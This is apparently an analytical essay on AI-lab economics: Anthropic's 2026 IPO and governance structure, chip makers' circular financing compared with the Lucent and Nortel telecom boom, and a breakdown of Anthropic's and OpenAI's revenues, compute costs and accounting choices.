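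The offer price valued Anthropic at about 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. Investors must have expected a lot of growth, but the price doesn't show whether they expected it to come from selling the same kind of product to more customers or from a research breakthrough. In *Anthropic*, a note for the data firm PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) considered the company's quality "confirmed" but its price "pending", even at the lower valuation in May.

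### Control of the research

Anthropic's public shareholders are like donors to a research institute, who don't usually expect to run it, although the shareholders do expect a return. Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026) quotes The Register's summary that the company is inviting Wall Street to "bankroll Anthropic's AI ambitions, but not necessarily to call the shots". Anthropic has five classes of shares, and its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) kept the same basic arrangement.

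| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |

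The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in Anthropic and have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. The trust is meant to help keep the company to its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The founders' 50.1% does not let them choose the trust's directors. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, and he expects the founders to run the company for as long as enough of them stay. He also thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

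Anthropic, like OpenAI, is a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh the interests of the people it affects as well as those of its shareholders. Under Delaware law, however, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, even if the company's conduct harms other people.

The trust and the company's legal form allow Anthropic to put research ahead of sales but don't require it, and the founders have already used some of that freedom. Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next big training run by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, although Mowshowitz had concluded from the filing that the company would not slow down on its own. Public shareholders could not have outvoted the founders on the delay.

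The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the board of OpenAI's public benefit corporation and can remove its members. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation held about 26% of the company. It also received the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, so it would gain further from the kind of success the research view describes.

OpenAI's history shows the limits of formal control. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman. Almost all of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many of them stood to make money from a planned sale of their OpenAI shares. Altman returned within a week. The board had the legal power to choose who ran the research, but could do little with it once the researchers and the main funder sided with Altman.

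### How revenue shapes the research

The main reply to the research view is that the labs have since become businesses. Azhar concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic is "no longer a lab" but a business with satisfied customers, cash flow and funds in reserve. According to a commentary White quotes in *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, the success of ChatGPT turned OpenAI from a research lab into an "accidental consumer tech company" divided by internal conflict, and OpenAI lost many talented people to Anthropic as a result.

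Customers influence research even when nobody intends it. Serving them takes chips and engineers that research could also use, and a project that improves next quarter's product is easier to defend than one that may produce nothing after five years. Parekh credits Anthropic's growth to the coding tool Claude Code and the office assistant Claude Cowork. A researcher there presumably has a better chance of getting more compute if the work would improve one of those products.

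At Anthropic, though, commercial and research aims overlap more than this reply suggests. An AI that writes better software is easier to sell and more useful for building the next AI, so the company might have focused on coding even without customers. The conflict is likely to be sharper over work that helps with neither, such as safety research that delays a release or basic science with no obvious product.

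Public shareholders may add to the pressure despite having few votes. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares on offer for individual investors, many of whom will probably judge it by its quarterly results. Staff also hold shares, and could sell 10% of them on the first day, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. A lower share price makes their pay worth less and helps other labs hire them.

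It also makes raising new money more expensive. Anthropic's cash in June and all the proceeds of the listing total about $213 billion, while Parekh puts the company's compute commitments at around $800 billion. The founders can outvote shareholders who want more attention to sales, but they still need customers or new investors to pay for most of those commitments.

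## The view that chip suppliers are financing their own demand

A chip maker that invests in a customer or guarantees its debts may be paying for some of its own sales. On this view, part of the demand for AI chips exists only because of this support, so chip sales overstate how much people and businesses will pay to use AI.

This can happen without fraud. Suppose a lab's customers pay enough to support $10 billion of chip purchases a year, and a chip maker's backing lets the lab buy $15 billion worth. The chip maker reports $15 billion of real sales. Investors see the growth and value both companies more highly, which helps pay for the next year's chips. The extra $5 billion will prove sound if the lab's revenue catches up, but the sales figures don't show whether it will.

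Concern that chip suppliers were financing their own demand was already common in November 2025, when Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) quoted an analyst who summed up investors' doubts as "Is this demand real?" A year later, the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warned that "circular financing is making intrinsic demand hard to gauge". That is a weaker claim, since demand can be hard to measure without being overstated.

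A small amount of support can also make a large sale possible. If a bank will lend $800 million for chips only when the seller guarantees $200 million of the loan, the whole purchase depends on the guarantee.

### Four ways to help a customer buy

Suppose a chip maker called Alder sells $1 billion of chips to Hazel, a young company that rents out computing power. Hazel fails two years later, when its used chips would sell for $300 million.

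Alder can fund the purchase itself by buying $1 billion of new shares in Hazel, which then spends the money on Alder's chips. Alder has its cash back, has recorded $1 billion of sales and owns part of Hazel. When Hazel fails, its creditors divide the $300 million from the chips and Alder's shares are worth nothing. In practice, a seller usually puts up only part of the money, and other investors share the loss. While Hazel is doing well, its rising value also adds to Alder's profits. Such gains probably explain why Nvidia's earnings per share for the quarter to July 2026 were higher under standard accounting than on its adjusted measure, as The Next Web noted.

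In the other arrangements, Hazel puts in $200 million of its shareholders' money and borrows $800 million from a lender. When it fails, the shareholders lose all $200 million and Hazel still owes $500 million.

Alder can guarantee the loan. It spends nothing at first and receives $1 billion for its chips. After Hazel fails, the lender sells the chips for $300 million and collects the missing $200 million from Alder. If Alder has guaranteed Hazel's rent on a data centre instead, it has to pay the landlord until someone finds a new tenant. If Alder had lent Hazel the money directly, it would face the same $200 million loss but would have put up its own cash from the start.

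With a residual value guarantee, which is narrower, Alder promises only that the chips will be worth at least $400 million after two years. They sell for $300 million, so Alder pays $100 million and the lender loses the other $100 million. If Hazel had failed during a shortage and the chips had sold for $450 million, Alder would have paid nothing. But AI companies are most likely to fail when demand for their chips is low. GPU makers often combine these guarantees with share purchases, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a summary of a US Federal Reserve report. If the customer fails, a seller that has done both can lose money on the shares as well as the guarantee.

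Finally, Alder can rent back some of the capacity it has sold, for $100 million a year over four years. Under a take-or-pay contract, it owes the rent even if it leaves the machines idle. This is an ordinary purchase if Alder needs the computing for its own research, but otherwise Alder is returning $400 million of the sale price in instalments. When Hazel fails, the lender can find another company to run the machines and may be able to make Alder pay the remaining $200 million.

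In 2026 Nvidia introduced a variant of this, in which it promises a cloud company a minimum income from part of a data centre and takes a share of any income above that. If Alder promised Hazel $200 million a year and renters paid only $150 million, Alder would owe Hazel $50 million, even though Hazel was still in business. If renters paid $300 million, Alder would receive part of the extra $100 million. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Colette Kress, then its finance chief, said that "we get paid twice" under this model.

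| Alder's support | Alder's loss | Lender's loss | When the loss reaches Alder's accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying shares | $1 billion | No lender involved | When Alder marks down the shares, for example after Hazel raises money at a lower price |
| Guaranteeing the loan | $200 million | None | When Alder judges that it will probably have to pay |
| Guaranteeing the resale value | $100 million | $100 million | When Alder expects the chips to sell for less than it promised |
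| Renting back capacity | Up to $200 million | Whatever Alder's rent and the other capacity fail to cover | As each payment falls due, or sooner if Alder has no use for the capacity |

In all four cases, Alder reports about $1 billion of sales when it delivers the chips and does not reduce that figure when Hazel fails. It records the loss later under another heading, such as investment losses or provisions for bad debts, so an investor who follows only Alder's sales will miss it.

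### Fictitious sales, early sales and hidden risk

People who object to circular financing may be claiming that the sales are fictitious, that the seller has brought future sales forward, or that the seller has hidden its own risk. Different evidence would support each claim.

A sale is fictitious if the buyer never really takes the goods, or can return them under a secret agreement. The evidence would be chips that never left a warehouse or machines that nobody switched on. Few critics of the chip makers allege this. Kress said in August 2026 that Nvidia's computing was "fully utilized across every cloud we serve", which would be hard to reconcile with fictitious sales. But a chip in use does not prove that there is a paying customer, because it may be training a model with investors' money.

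A seller brings sales forward when it persuades customers to buy this year what they would otherwise have bought next year. Signs include easier payment terms, growing unpaid bills, uninstalled equipment and, eventually, a drop in orders. Nvidia shows some of these signs. Tunguz (2026), an investor who writes about technology companies, reports that the average time Nvidia took to collect payment rose from 45 to 60 days and that customers owed it $63 billion. He links the longer terms to buyers outside the largest cloud companies. Nvidia says it gave some financially strong customers more time to pay for large orders. Wallstreetcn (2026), a Chinese financial news site, reports that five companies, widely thought to be the biggest technology firms, owed 70% of the total, which fits Nvidia's explanation better. Sellers also can't easily bring forward sales of a product that has sold out.

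Critics who allege hidden risk accept that the sales are real and on time, but say the seller has kept part of the buyer's risk. A guarantee barely shows up as a debt until someone is likely to have to pay. This charge has the best evidence of the three, and large guarantees for a few weak customers would support it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that the Federal Reserve counted over $3 trillion of leases, contracts and guarantees that do not appear as debt at seven large companies, including Nvidia. Much of that is unrelated to sellers helping buyers, and the Fed cautions that the figure is not directly comparable with debt. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned that this opacity can make a sell-off worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides".

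The risks may also be connected. *NVIDIA, the Circle at Rest* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) argues that one company's credit standing affects the value of four separate arrangements on Nvidia's books. Bad news about that company could make all four more costly at once.

Nvidia publishes the maximum it could owe under its guarantees, so "hidden" is too strong a word for them. The rating agency S&P has also explained how it would count resale guarantees for weaker borrowers as debt, using the gap between the unpaid loan and the chips' depreciated value. Outsiders would find it much harder to estimate how much Nvidia would have to pay in a slump.

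### Lucent, Nortel and the telecom boom

The precedent usually cited is the telecom boom of the late 1990s. The US Telecommunications Act of 1996 encouraged new companies to compete with the established phone carriers. These companies had little money to build networks, so equipment makers lent it to them. Jato Communications, a start-up in Denver, got a $50 million credit line from Lucent in early 1999 to buy nearly all the equipment for its broadband network. Jato would probably never have launched without Lucent, according to eWeek's *Defaults Still Haunt Lucent* (2001).

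Lucent was the most aggressive of these lenders, according to Tech Monitor. The magazine CFO reported a Lehman Brothers estimate that Lucent's customer-financing commitments had reached $7.2 billion by 31 March 2000, about 19% of its sales in the previous financial year. eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* gives a lower figure, $5.7 billion, for the credit Lucent committed to customers in 2000. Lucent's Canadian rival Nortel had $4.1 billion of such commitments at the end of 2000. Even Cisco, which had done almost no customer financing before 2000, had lent about $340 million by the end of May.

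Treasury & Risk (2002) describes how Lucent's sales team pushed the finance department aside. Lucent ignored warnings from some of its own staff about customers' credit because lending to those customers kept its sales growing at the double-digit rates that Wall Street liked.

Nortel brought sales forward more directly, by recording some while the goods were still in its own warehouses. Accounting rules allow this if the customer asks for the arrangement and has firmly committed to buy. The US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Nortel's salespeople had instead sought out customers for these deals, including some with no obvious need for the equipment that quarter. In 2005 Nortel acknowledged that about $1 billion of the revenue belonged in later years, according to *How the telecom boom pushed Nortel into questionable behaviour*.

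Around the end of 2000, investors stopped funding the new carriers. Lucent used up $2.2 billion of cash in the last three months of that year, and by February 2001 it was in tense talks with its banks about more credit. The Los Angeles Times' *Nortel, Corning Plunge on Outlook* reports that Nortel's shares fell by a third in one day, to $20, after it warned that the US slowdown would last for most of the year.

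Winstar, which sold wireless broadband to businesses, filed for bankruptcy that April after missing about $75 million of interest payments, despite several extensions from Lucent. Gregson (2001) reported in *Winstar bankruptcy, lawsuit detail ugly side of vendor financing* that Winstar then sued Lucent for $10 billion, accusing it of breaking a five-year supply agreement. In 2009 a US appeals court upheld an order for Lucent to return $188 million that Winstar had repaid shortly before the bankruptcy. The courts found that Lucent had enough power over Winstar to press it into buying equipment it did not need.

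Other suppliers had similar losses. Nortel had extended $150 million of credit to NETtel, a carrier whose assets drew a top bid of $21.4 million after it went bankrupt. Even if Nortel had received all of that, it would have recovered 14% of the credit. In June 2001 Nortel set aside $300 million for bad debts. When the Turkish operator Telsim defaulted on a $719 million loan from Nokia, Nokia lost more than $3 billion of market value in a day, according to Euromoney's *Vendor finance*. The drop was more than four times the size of the loan, perhaps because investors had started to worry about Nokia's other customers.

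According to the FDIC, telecom companies accounted for 25.8% of the value of all corporate bond defaults in 2001, up from 13.3% a year earlier. Lucent and Nortel both reported what *Telecom turmoil* (La Monica, 2001) called "staggering losses" and laid off thousands of workers.

Bad loans were only a small part of those losses. Nortel lost about $27 billion in 2001, much of it from writing down companies it had bought at boom prices. The suppliers were hurt more by customers that stopped buying, including many that had never borrowed from them. The size of a chip maker's guarantees may likewise be a poor guide to how much it would lose in a slump.

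The fibre networks mostly outlasted the companies that built them. Global Crossing and Williams Communications went bankrupt, but their cables stayed in use under new owners. Metromedia Fiber Network, which had defaulted on an interest payment to Nortel, came out of bankruptcy as AboveNet, and another fibre company, Zayo, bought it for about $2.2 billion in 2012. Internet users continued to benefit from the networks, but the original shareholders and lenders bore much of the cost. AI chips are unlikely to benefit later users for as long, because they go out of date much sooner than fibre, which can work for decades.

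### Nvidia's defence

Kress answered the charge on Nvidia's August call. "We know some will call this circular financing," she said. "We see it differently." She later became Nvidia's interim chief executive, when Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026.

She argued that the labs have plenty of customers but are growing faster than their credit allows. They lack the decades-long contracts and strong credit ratings that lenders want before financing a data centre, so Nvidia supports them with investments and guarantees. She expected the labs that rely on this support to provide roughly a quarter of Nvidia's business the following year, with the rest coming from buyers that had strong credit or a backer with strong credit. Nvidia had put nearly $50 billion into frontier labs. She described this as a small fraction of its expected free cash flow over the same period, and she expected excellent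 returns.

Kress also stressed that "We're not making loans" and that independent lenders judge each deal on its merits. But a guarantee can cost Nvidia as much as a loan if the borrower fails. She had just explained that Nvidia's promise of minimum revenue "gives lenders the confidence to underwrite the project", and a lender with that promise has less reason to ask whether the project could survive without it.

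"Our risk is limited," she said, because another customer could use the same chips. That would limit the risk if one lab failed while others were short of compute, but much less so if several labs cut back together, as the new telecom carriers did.

Her best evidence is the shortage. Nvidia expected to grow by about 70% in its next financial year, while customers' forecasts pointed to growth of 100%. If Nvidia could sell every chip to someone else, its support would mainly affect who gets the chips. But some of the orders it can't fill come from the labs it supports, so we can't tell from the shortage how much customers would buy without help.

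Nvidia may also want to keep the labs as customers. Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, pointed out on the call that OpenAI and Anthropic are both designing their own chips. Huang replied that he had "100% confidence" they would keep using Nvidia's for a long time.

### The ordinary case for lending to customers

Car makers lend to people who buy their cars, and aircraft makers help airlines pay for planes. The seller understands the equipment and can often resell it more easily than a bank could. Seller financing is useful when a buyer has real customers but no credit history. A young cloud company may have many clients on one-year contracts, while its lender wants a single client to commit for most of the loan's term. A guarantee from the seller can substitute for that commitment until the company has a credit history. Cape Fear Advisors reports that Nvidia's largest set of resale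 guarantees ends once the customer earns a credit rating.

A seller can also take risks that a bank can't. Suppose Hazel wants to borrow $1 billion for a year to buy chips from Alder, and there is a one-in-five chance that Hazel fails and repays nothing. A bank would have to charge 25% interest to break even. If the chips cost Alder $250 million to make, Alder gains $750 million when Hazel repays and loses $250 million when it doesn't. The average gain is $550 million, so Alder would be right to make the sale if nobody else wanted the chips.

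The same calculation shows why a seller's backing is weak evidence that a customer is financially sound. Alder can make money on average from customers that no sensible bank would lend to. In IT World Canada's *Telecom equipment giants rethink the value of vendor financing model*, Lawrence Surtees, an analyst at the research firm IDC, says that vendor financing attracts "much more risky borrowers".

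If another buyer would pay $1 billion in cash during a shortage, Alder could make a certain $750 million, so lending to Hazel instead would cost it $200 million on average. Sellers are therefore more tempted to support weak customers when the shortage ends and they have chips they can't otherwise sell.

### More cash than Lucent had

Lucent was lending to customers while running out of money. Nvidia returned about $26 billion to shareholders in the quarter to July 2026, according to its results, and could keep that cash if it needed it. Many of Nvidia's customers are also stronger than Lucent's were, since the largest cloud companies have profits from older businesses, which few of the new telecom carriers had.

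Relative to its sales, though, Nvidia may be more exposed than Lucent was. Its guarantees could cost up to $108.5 billion, or about 28% of its annualised sales that quarter, compared with 19% for Lucent's commitments. The two percentages are calculated differently, and Nvidia would owe the full amount only if everything went wrong and the chips were worthless.

The investment bank Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia to have about $350 billion more cash than debt by the end of 2028, even after counting its guarantees and similar promises, Wallstreetcn reports. The bank also tested a case in which Nvidia's growth levels off, and found that its debts would remain manageable. That case is milder than what happened to the telecom suppliers, whose sales fell steeply. In a slump like theirs, Nvidia would have to pay on its guarantees just as its income was shrinking. It would probably have the cash to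 pay, and would lose far more from the drop in chip sales than from the guarantees.

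## Whether a lab's sales cover its costs

Chip purchases are less likely to collapse if the labs' customers already pay for them. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's business brought in more cash than it used, even after paying for research. OpenAI's sales covered a little under half of its costs in the third quarter.

Anthropic's figures are more reliable than OpenAI's, because Anthropic had to publish accounts before it could sell shares to the public, while OpenAI's quarterly figures come from press reports. Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October covers the six months to June, and an amendment of 2 November adds the three months to September. The 2026 accounts are unaudited (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

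### Anthropic's 2026 results

| | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.29 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $2.4 billion | About $3 billion (estimate) |
| Gross margin | 85% | 80–85% (assumed) |
| All compute | $8.9 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Compute outside the cost of revenue, mostly research | At least $6.5 billion | About $7 billion (estimate) |
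| Adjusted operating profit | $1.62 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.69 billion | $0.57 billion |
| Loss from revaluing convertible notes and similar financing | $72.4 billion | $21.9 billion |
| Net loss | $80.7 billion | $23.3 billion |
| Cash from operations | $3.9 billion | $2.6 billion |

Most of these figures come from the two filings, as reported by Sacra, Tully and Rijo. The first half's cost of revenue comes from *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Sacra reports some items only for nine months and for the third quarter, so the first-half figures for compute and revaluation are the nine-month figures minus the third-quarter ones. The third-quarter estimates assume that Anthropic's gross margin stayed between 80% and 85%, in line with the first half and with The Next Web's report of a margin above 80% in September.

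In the third quarter, customers paid Anthropic $17.0 billion and serving them cost about $3 billion, leaving a gross profit of roughly $14 billion. The rest of its compute, mostly for research, cost about half of that gross profit. Staff cost another $1.7 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic’s compute costs rose to 58% of revenue last quarter, filing shows*), and a charge for charitable donations was $2.0 billion. Other costs, including marketing, offices and payments to the partners that sell Claude, came to about $3.9 billion. After all these costs, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, despite a gross margin above 80%.

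Anthropic's adjusted figure leaves out the donations and $1.1 billion of staff pay in shares, which turns the loss into a $2.5 billion profit. The net loss includes both, plus $21.9 billion for the rising value of convertible notes and similar financing and about $0.8 billion of other items outside the company's operations. Those other items came to about $7.7 billion in the first half.

### Why a rising valuation produces a loss

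Suppose an investor lends a lab $100 million and can take 1% of its shares instead of repayment. When the lab is worth $10 billion, that 1% is worth $100 million. If a new funding round values the lab at $25 billion, the same 1% is worth $250 million, and the lab records a $150 million loss without paying anyone. Once the investor takes the shares, the lab removes the debt from its accounts and stops revaluing it each year.

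Other shareholders do bear a cost, because they give up 1% of a company that has become more valuable. But they agreed to that when the lab borrowed the money, and the size of their loss depends on how highly investors value the lab, not on how much it spends. Anthropic's valuation more than doubled between February and late May 2026, so the biggest charge came in the first half. If its valuation had fallen instead, its reported net loss would have been far smaller.

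Anthropic's entire compute bill was less than half of its net loss in the third quarter and about a ninth of it in the first half, so some press reports cannot be right in blaming the loss on computing. Mowshowitz considers the notes "already de facto converted" into shares. If so, the charges from them should soon stop.

### What the adjusted profit leaves out

Share-based pay is a real cost, even though it uses no cash. Anthropic's staff accept shares in place of some of the salary they could earn elsewhere, which leaves the other shareholders with a smaller part of the company. If the share price fell far enough, Anthropic would have to offer more shares or more cash to keep the same people. An adjusted profit that leaves out share-based pay therefore overstates what the business earns for its owners.

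The donation charge is easier to exclude. Anthropic matches its employees' gifts to charity, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the $2 billion charge for this used no cash. The charge was larger than the quarter's whole staff bill and was unrelated to serving customers or training models. It may recur if employees who became rich through the share sale keep donating.

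Profit after share-based pay but before the donations is probably the fairest measure of how the business did. By that measure, Anthropic made $974 million in the second quarter and about $1.4 billion in the third, or 8% of revenue in both. The adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15% over the same period. Most of the difference between the two trends comes from share-based pay, which seems to have fallen slightly, from about $1.2 billion to $1.1 billion, while sales grew by almost half. Dina reports that staff costs fell slightly because some employees' share options had fully vested, so Anthropic had finished spreading the cost of those awards over the years the employees worked to earn them.

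Anthropic's operations brought in about $2.6 billion in cash in the third quarter despite the operating loss, mainly because about $3.1 billion of its costs came from the donations and share-based pay, which used no cash. In the first nine months of 2025, its operations used about $2 billion in cash.

Cash from operations does not count equipment purchases, so it can make a company look healthier than it is. This matters little for Anthropic so far, because it rents nearly all of its computers and cash from operations already reflects the rent. Tully put its capital spending at $482 million in the first half. The measure will become less useful as Anthropic starts buying its own chips for data centres that other companies operate.

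### How much went on research

Kahn reported that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in the first half on "computing and infrastructure costs for research and development of future models". Other reports based on the same filings imply that it spent less than $9 billion on all computing.

The amended accounts show that Anthropic cannot have spent $9.7 billion on research compute in the first half of the year, because all its compute and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion in that period ($18.8 billion for the first nine months, less $9.9 billion for the third quarter). If it had spent $9.7 billion on research compute and $2.4 billion on serving customers, it would have earned only $1.35 for each dollar of compute, rather than the $1.82 in the accounts.

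The $9.7 billion is most likely Anthropic's whole research and development expense, including researchers' salaries and shares. If so, subtracting it and the cost of revenue from total operating costs of $17.0 billion leaves about $4.9 billion for sales, administration and other expenses, a believable amount for a company with $16.3 billion of revenue and many sales through partners.

Anthropic therefore probably spent nearer to $6.5 billion on compute for research, which is what remains of the $8.9 billion after subtracting the cost of revenue. The remainder may be a little higher, because the cost of revenue can include expenses other than computing, such as customer support. Some of the remainder may also not be research, since it could include answering free users and the staff's own use of Claude.

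### Why compute took more of each dollar

Anthropic spent 48% of its revenue on compute in the second quarter and 58% in the third. It reports the inverse, revenue per dollar of compute, which fell from $2.08 to $1.72.

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | $2.0 billion | About $3.0 billion | About 0.7 |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | About $3.4 billion | About 1.4 |
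| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 2.08 |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 1.72 |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its compute. It had told investors to expect a second-quarter operating profit of $559 million on revenue of $10.9 billion, according to Futurum Group, and it beat both figures. In the third quarter, revenue growth slowed to 47%, while spending on compute rose by 78%.

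Anthropic attributes the weaker margin mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented under short-term commitments, about half of the quarter's total. Deutscher (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* that the company normally books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and that demand was higher than it expected. Renting at short notice during a shortage is expensive. The $5 billion was the price of capacity for the quarter, although Deutscher calls it a "charge", which may suggest a one-off accounting loss like the one on the notes. Anthropic would have had to pay for most of that capacity under a long contract too.

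Anthropic hasn't said how much more the short-term capacity cost, but the accounts allow a rough test of its explanation. To keep compute at 48% of revenue, it would have had to spend about $1.7 billion less. Part of that gap comes from lower prices. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, and with the same usage, the excess would have been about $1.4 billion. If the short-term premium accounts for all of that, Anthropic paid around 40% more than it would have under a long contract. That is a large premium, though possible in a shortage, and some of the rise may instead reflect more research.

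Although the ratio fell, the amount Anthropic had left after paying for compute rose from $6.0 billion in the second quarter to $7.1 billion in the third. The extra compute was worth buying if it helped bring in the extra sales, even at a worse margin. Turning customers away would have protected the ratio but might have sent them to OpenAI.

Amodei had said that when a lab orders too little compute, serving customers takes capacity away from research. Anthropic seems to have avoided much of this trade-off in the third quarter by paying more for short-term capacity. Dina reports that TechCrunch thought the resulting dip in margins was more likely temporary than lasting. Anthropic plans to switch to long-term capacity as its dedicated data centres open, which should lower the cost of each unit of compute but commits the company to paying for that compute whether or not customers want it.

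### OpenAI's larger loss

The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Its costs on that measure were therefore about $21 billion, or about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic spent 85 cents per dollar of revenue on its own adjusted measure.

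The two adjusted figures may not be exactly comparable, since each company chooses what to exclude. But Anthropic's total operating costs, with nothing excluded, were $17.5 billion, so OpenAI spent more while selling less. No reasonable choice of adjustments would close the gap of more than $13 billion between their results.

OpenAI's sales probably cover a larger share of its costs than they did in 2025. Leaked accounts for that year, which Cape Fear Advisors treats as reported rather than filed, put revenue at $13.07 billion. OpenAI lost $20.92 billion at the operating level, and its net loss came to $60.4 billion. Sales covered 38% of costs in 2025 and about 48% in the third quarter of 2026. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the 2026 figure leaves out costs that the 2025 figure includes. A bigger company can also lose more money while covering a larger share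 of its costs, and OpenAI lost more than half as much in those three months as in all of 2025.

The 2025 accounts also show why net losses are a bad way to compare the labs. OpenAI's net loss was almost three times its operating loss. Anthropic's net loss that year was $41.97 billion, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026), on $4.6 billion of revenue. Anthropic would look much worse off than OpenAI if ranked by net loss as a share of sales, but its operations began to bring in cash a few months later.

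### Counting sales through partners

Anthropic is understood to record some of its sales through cloud platforms at the full price the customer pays (gross reporting), while OpenAI records certain cloud sales after the partner has taken its share (net reporting), according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*.

Suppose a customer pays $100 to use a model through a cloud platform. The platform keeps $20, and answering the customer costs the lab $15. The lab has $65 left however it does its accounts, but the other figures change:

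| How the lab counts the sale | Revenue | Gross margin | Left for the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full price, with the platform's share as a selling cost | $100 | 85% | $65 |
| Full price, with the platform's share as a cost of revenue | $100 | 65% | $65 |
| Only what the platform passes on | $80 | 81% | $65 |

Anthropic's gross margin above 80% excludes payments to partners, so it resembles the first row. Those payments were at most $3.9 billion in the third quarter, which is everything Anthropic spent apart from compute, staff and donations. If Anthropic had paid all of that to partners and counted it as a cost of revenue, its gross margin would have been about 60%. The actual margin with partner payments included would be higher, because the $3.9 billion also covered advertising, offices and lawyers. Even 60% is well above the 33% that Sevilla and colleagues estimated for OpenAI in 2025.

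The choice makes a bigger difference to revenue. In September 2026, news outlets widely reported OpenAI's annualized revenue as $70 billion. Axios then explained, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, that the figure had been adjusted upward to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. If the same ratio held over the whole quarter, OpenAI's $10 billion of revenue would have been about $14 billion by Anthropic's method, with no change to its loss. This rough calculation suggests that more than half of the apparent gap between the two companies' third-quarter sales came from accounting.

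Gross reporting also raises Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute, because it adds to revenue without adding to compute. A lab that sold more through partners could therefore report a better ratio without using its computers more efficiently.

Annualized revenue can also mislead when it is compared with a full year's costs. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue reached $80 billion by the end of October 2026, but four times its third-quarter revenue is only $68 billion. Both figures can be right for a growing company, since the first is based on the latest month and the second on a whole quarter. The gap was proportionally wider in earlier years. Amodei spoke of about $100 million of revenue in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024, presumably annualized, but the prospectus shows that the company earned $41 million and $386 million. The smaller figures still support his claim of tenfold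 yearly growth, but the larger ones would have made the company seem much closer to covering a full year's costs than it was.

### Free users

Free users raise a lab's costs without adding to its sales, at least at first. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, according to Sacra, and most people who use such services don't pay. In the study of GPT-5, free users accounted for 40–50% of OpenAI's inference spending, enough to cut its gross margin in half. Anthropic, by contrast, sells mainly to businesses that pay by use.

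A lab can count the cost of answering free users as a cost of revenue or, because free use may attract paying customers, as marketing. Larch, the imaginary lab with $100 million of sales, spends $40 million on inference, so its gross margin is 60%. If $15 million of that inference serves free users and Larch counts it as marketing instead, its gross margin rises to 75%, but its customers and operating loss stay the same.

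Gross margins are comparable only between labs that account for the cost of serving free users in the same way. The operating result avoids this problem because it includes that cost wherever the lab records it. For now, investors are paying for OpenAI's answers to free users. OpenAI can reasonably hope to turn some of these users into paying customers or show them advertisements, in which case part of its loss is an investment in a future business.

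### Research and serving customers

| Lab and period | Compute for research | Compute for serving customers | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion | About $2 billion | About 70% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | About $6.5 billion | Up to $2.4 billion | About 73% |
| MiniMax, before its listing | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
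| Z.ai, before its listing | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The estimates for OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025 come from Epoch AI, which had to rely on second-hand reports of the companies' accounts and calls its Anthropic figures "somewhat speculative". Judging by the filings, the estimates were close. Anthropic spent $4.4 billion on compute in the first nine months of 2025 and about $3.0 billion in the last three, a total of $7.4 billion, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of $6.8 billion. For MiniMax and Z.ai, Epoch AI used the documents they published before selling shares. OpenAI's split had moved to about half and half by 2025.

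Altman expected inference to take up a growing share of OpenAI's computing until sales "subsumed" the cost of training. Anthropic's sales have grown to cover its research, but inference has remained the smaller part of its computing because each dollar spent on it now brings in so much revenue. Tunguz reports that Anthropic's gross margin was –94% in 2024, meaning it spent $1.94 to earn a dollar. Kahn's figures imply a margin of about 12% in the first half of 2025, and a year later it was 85%.

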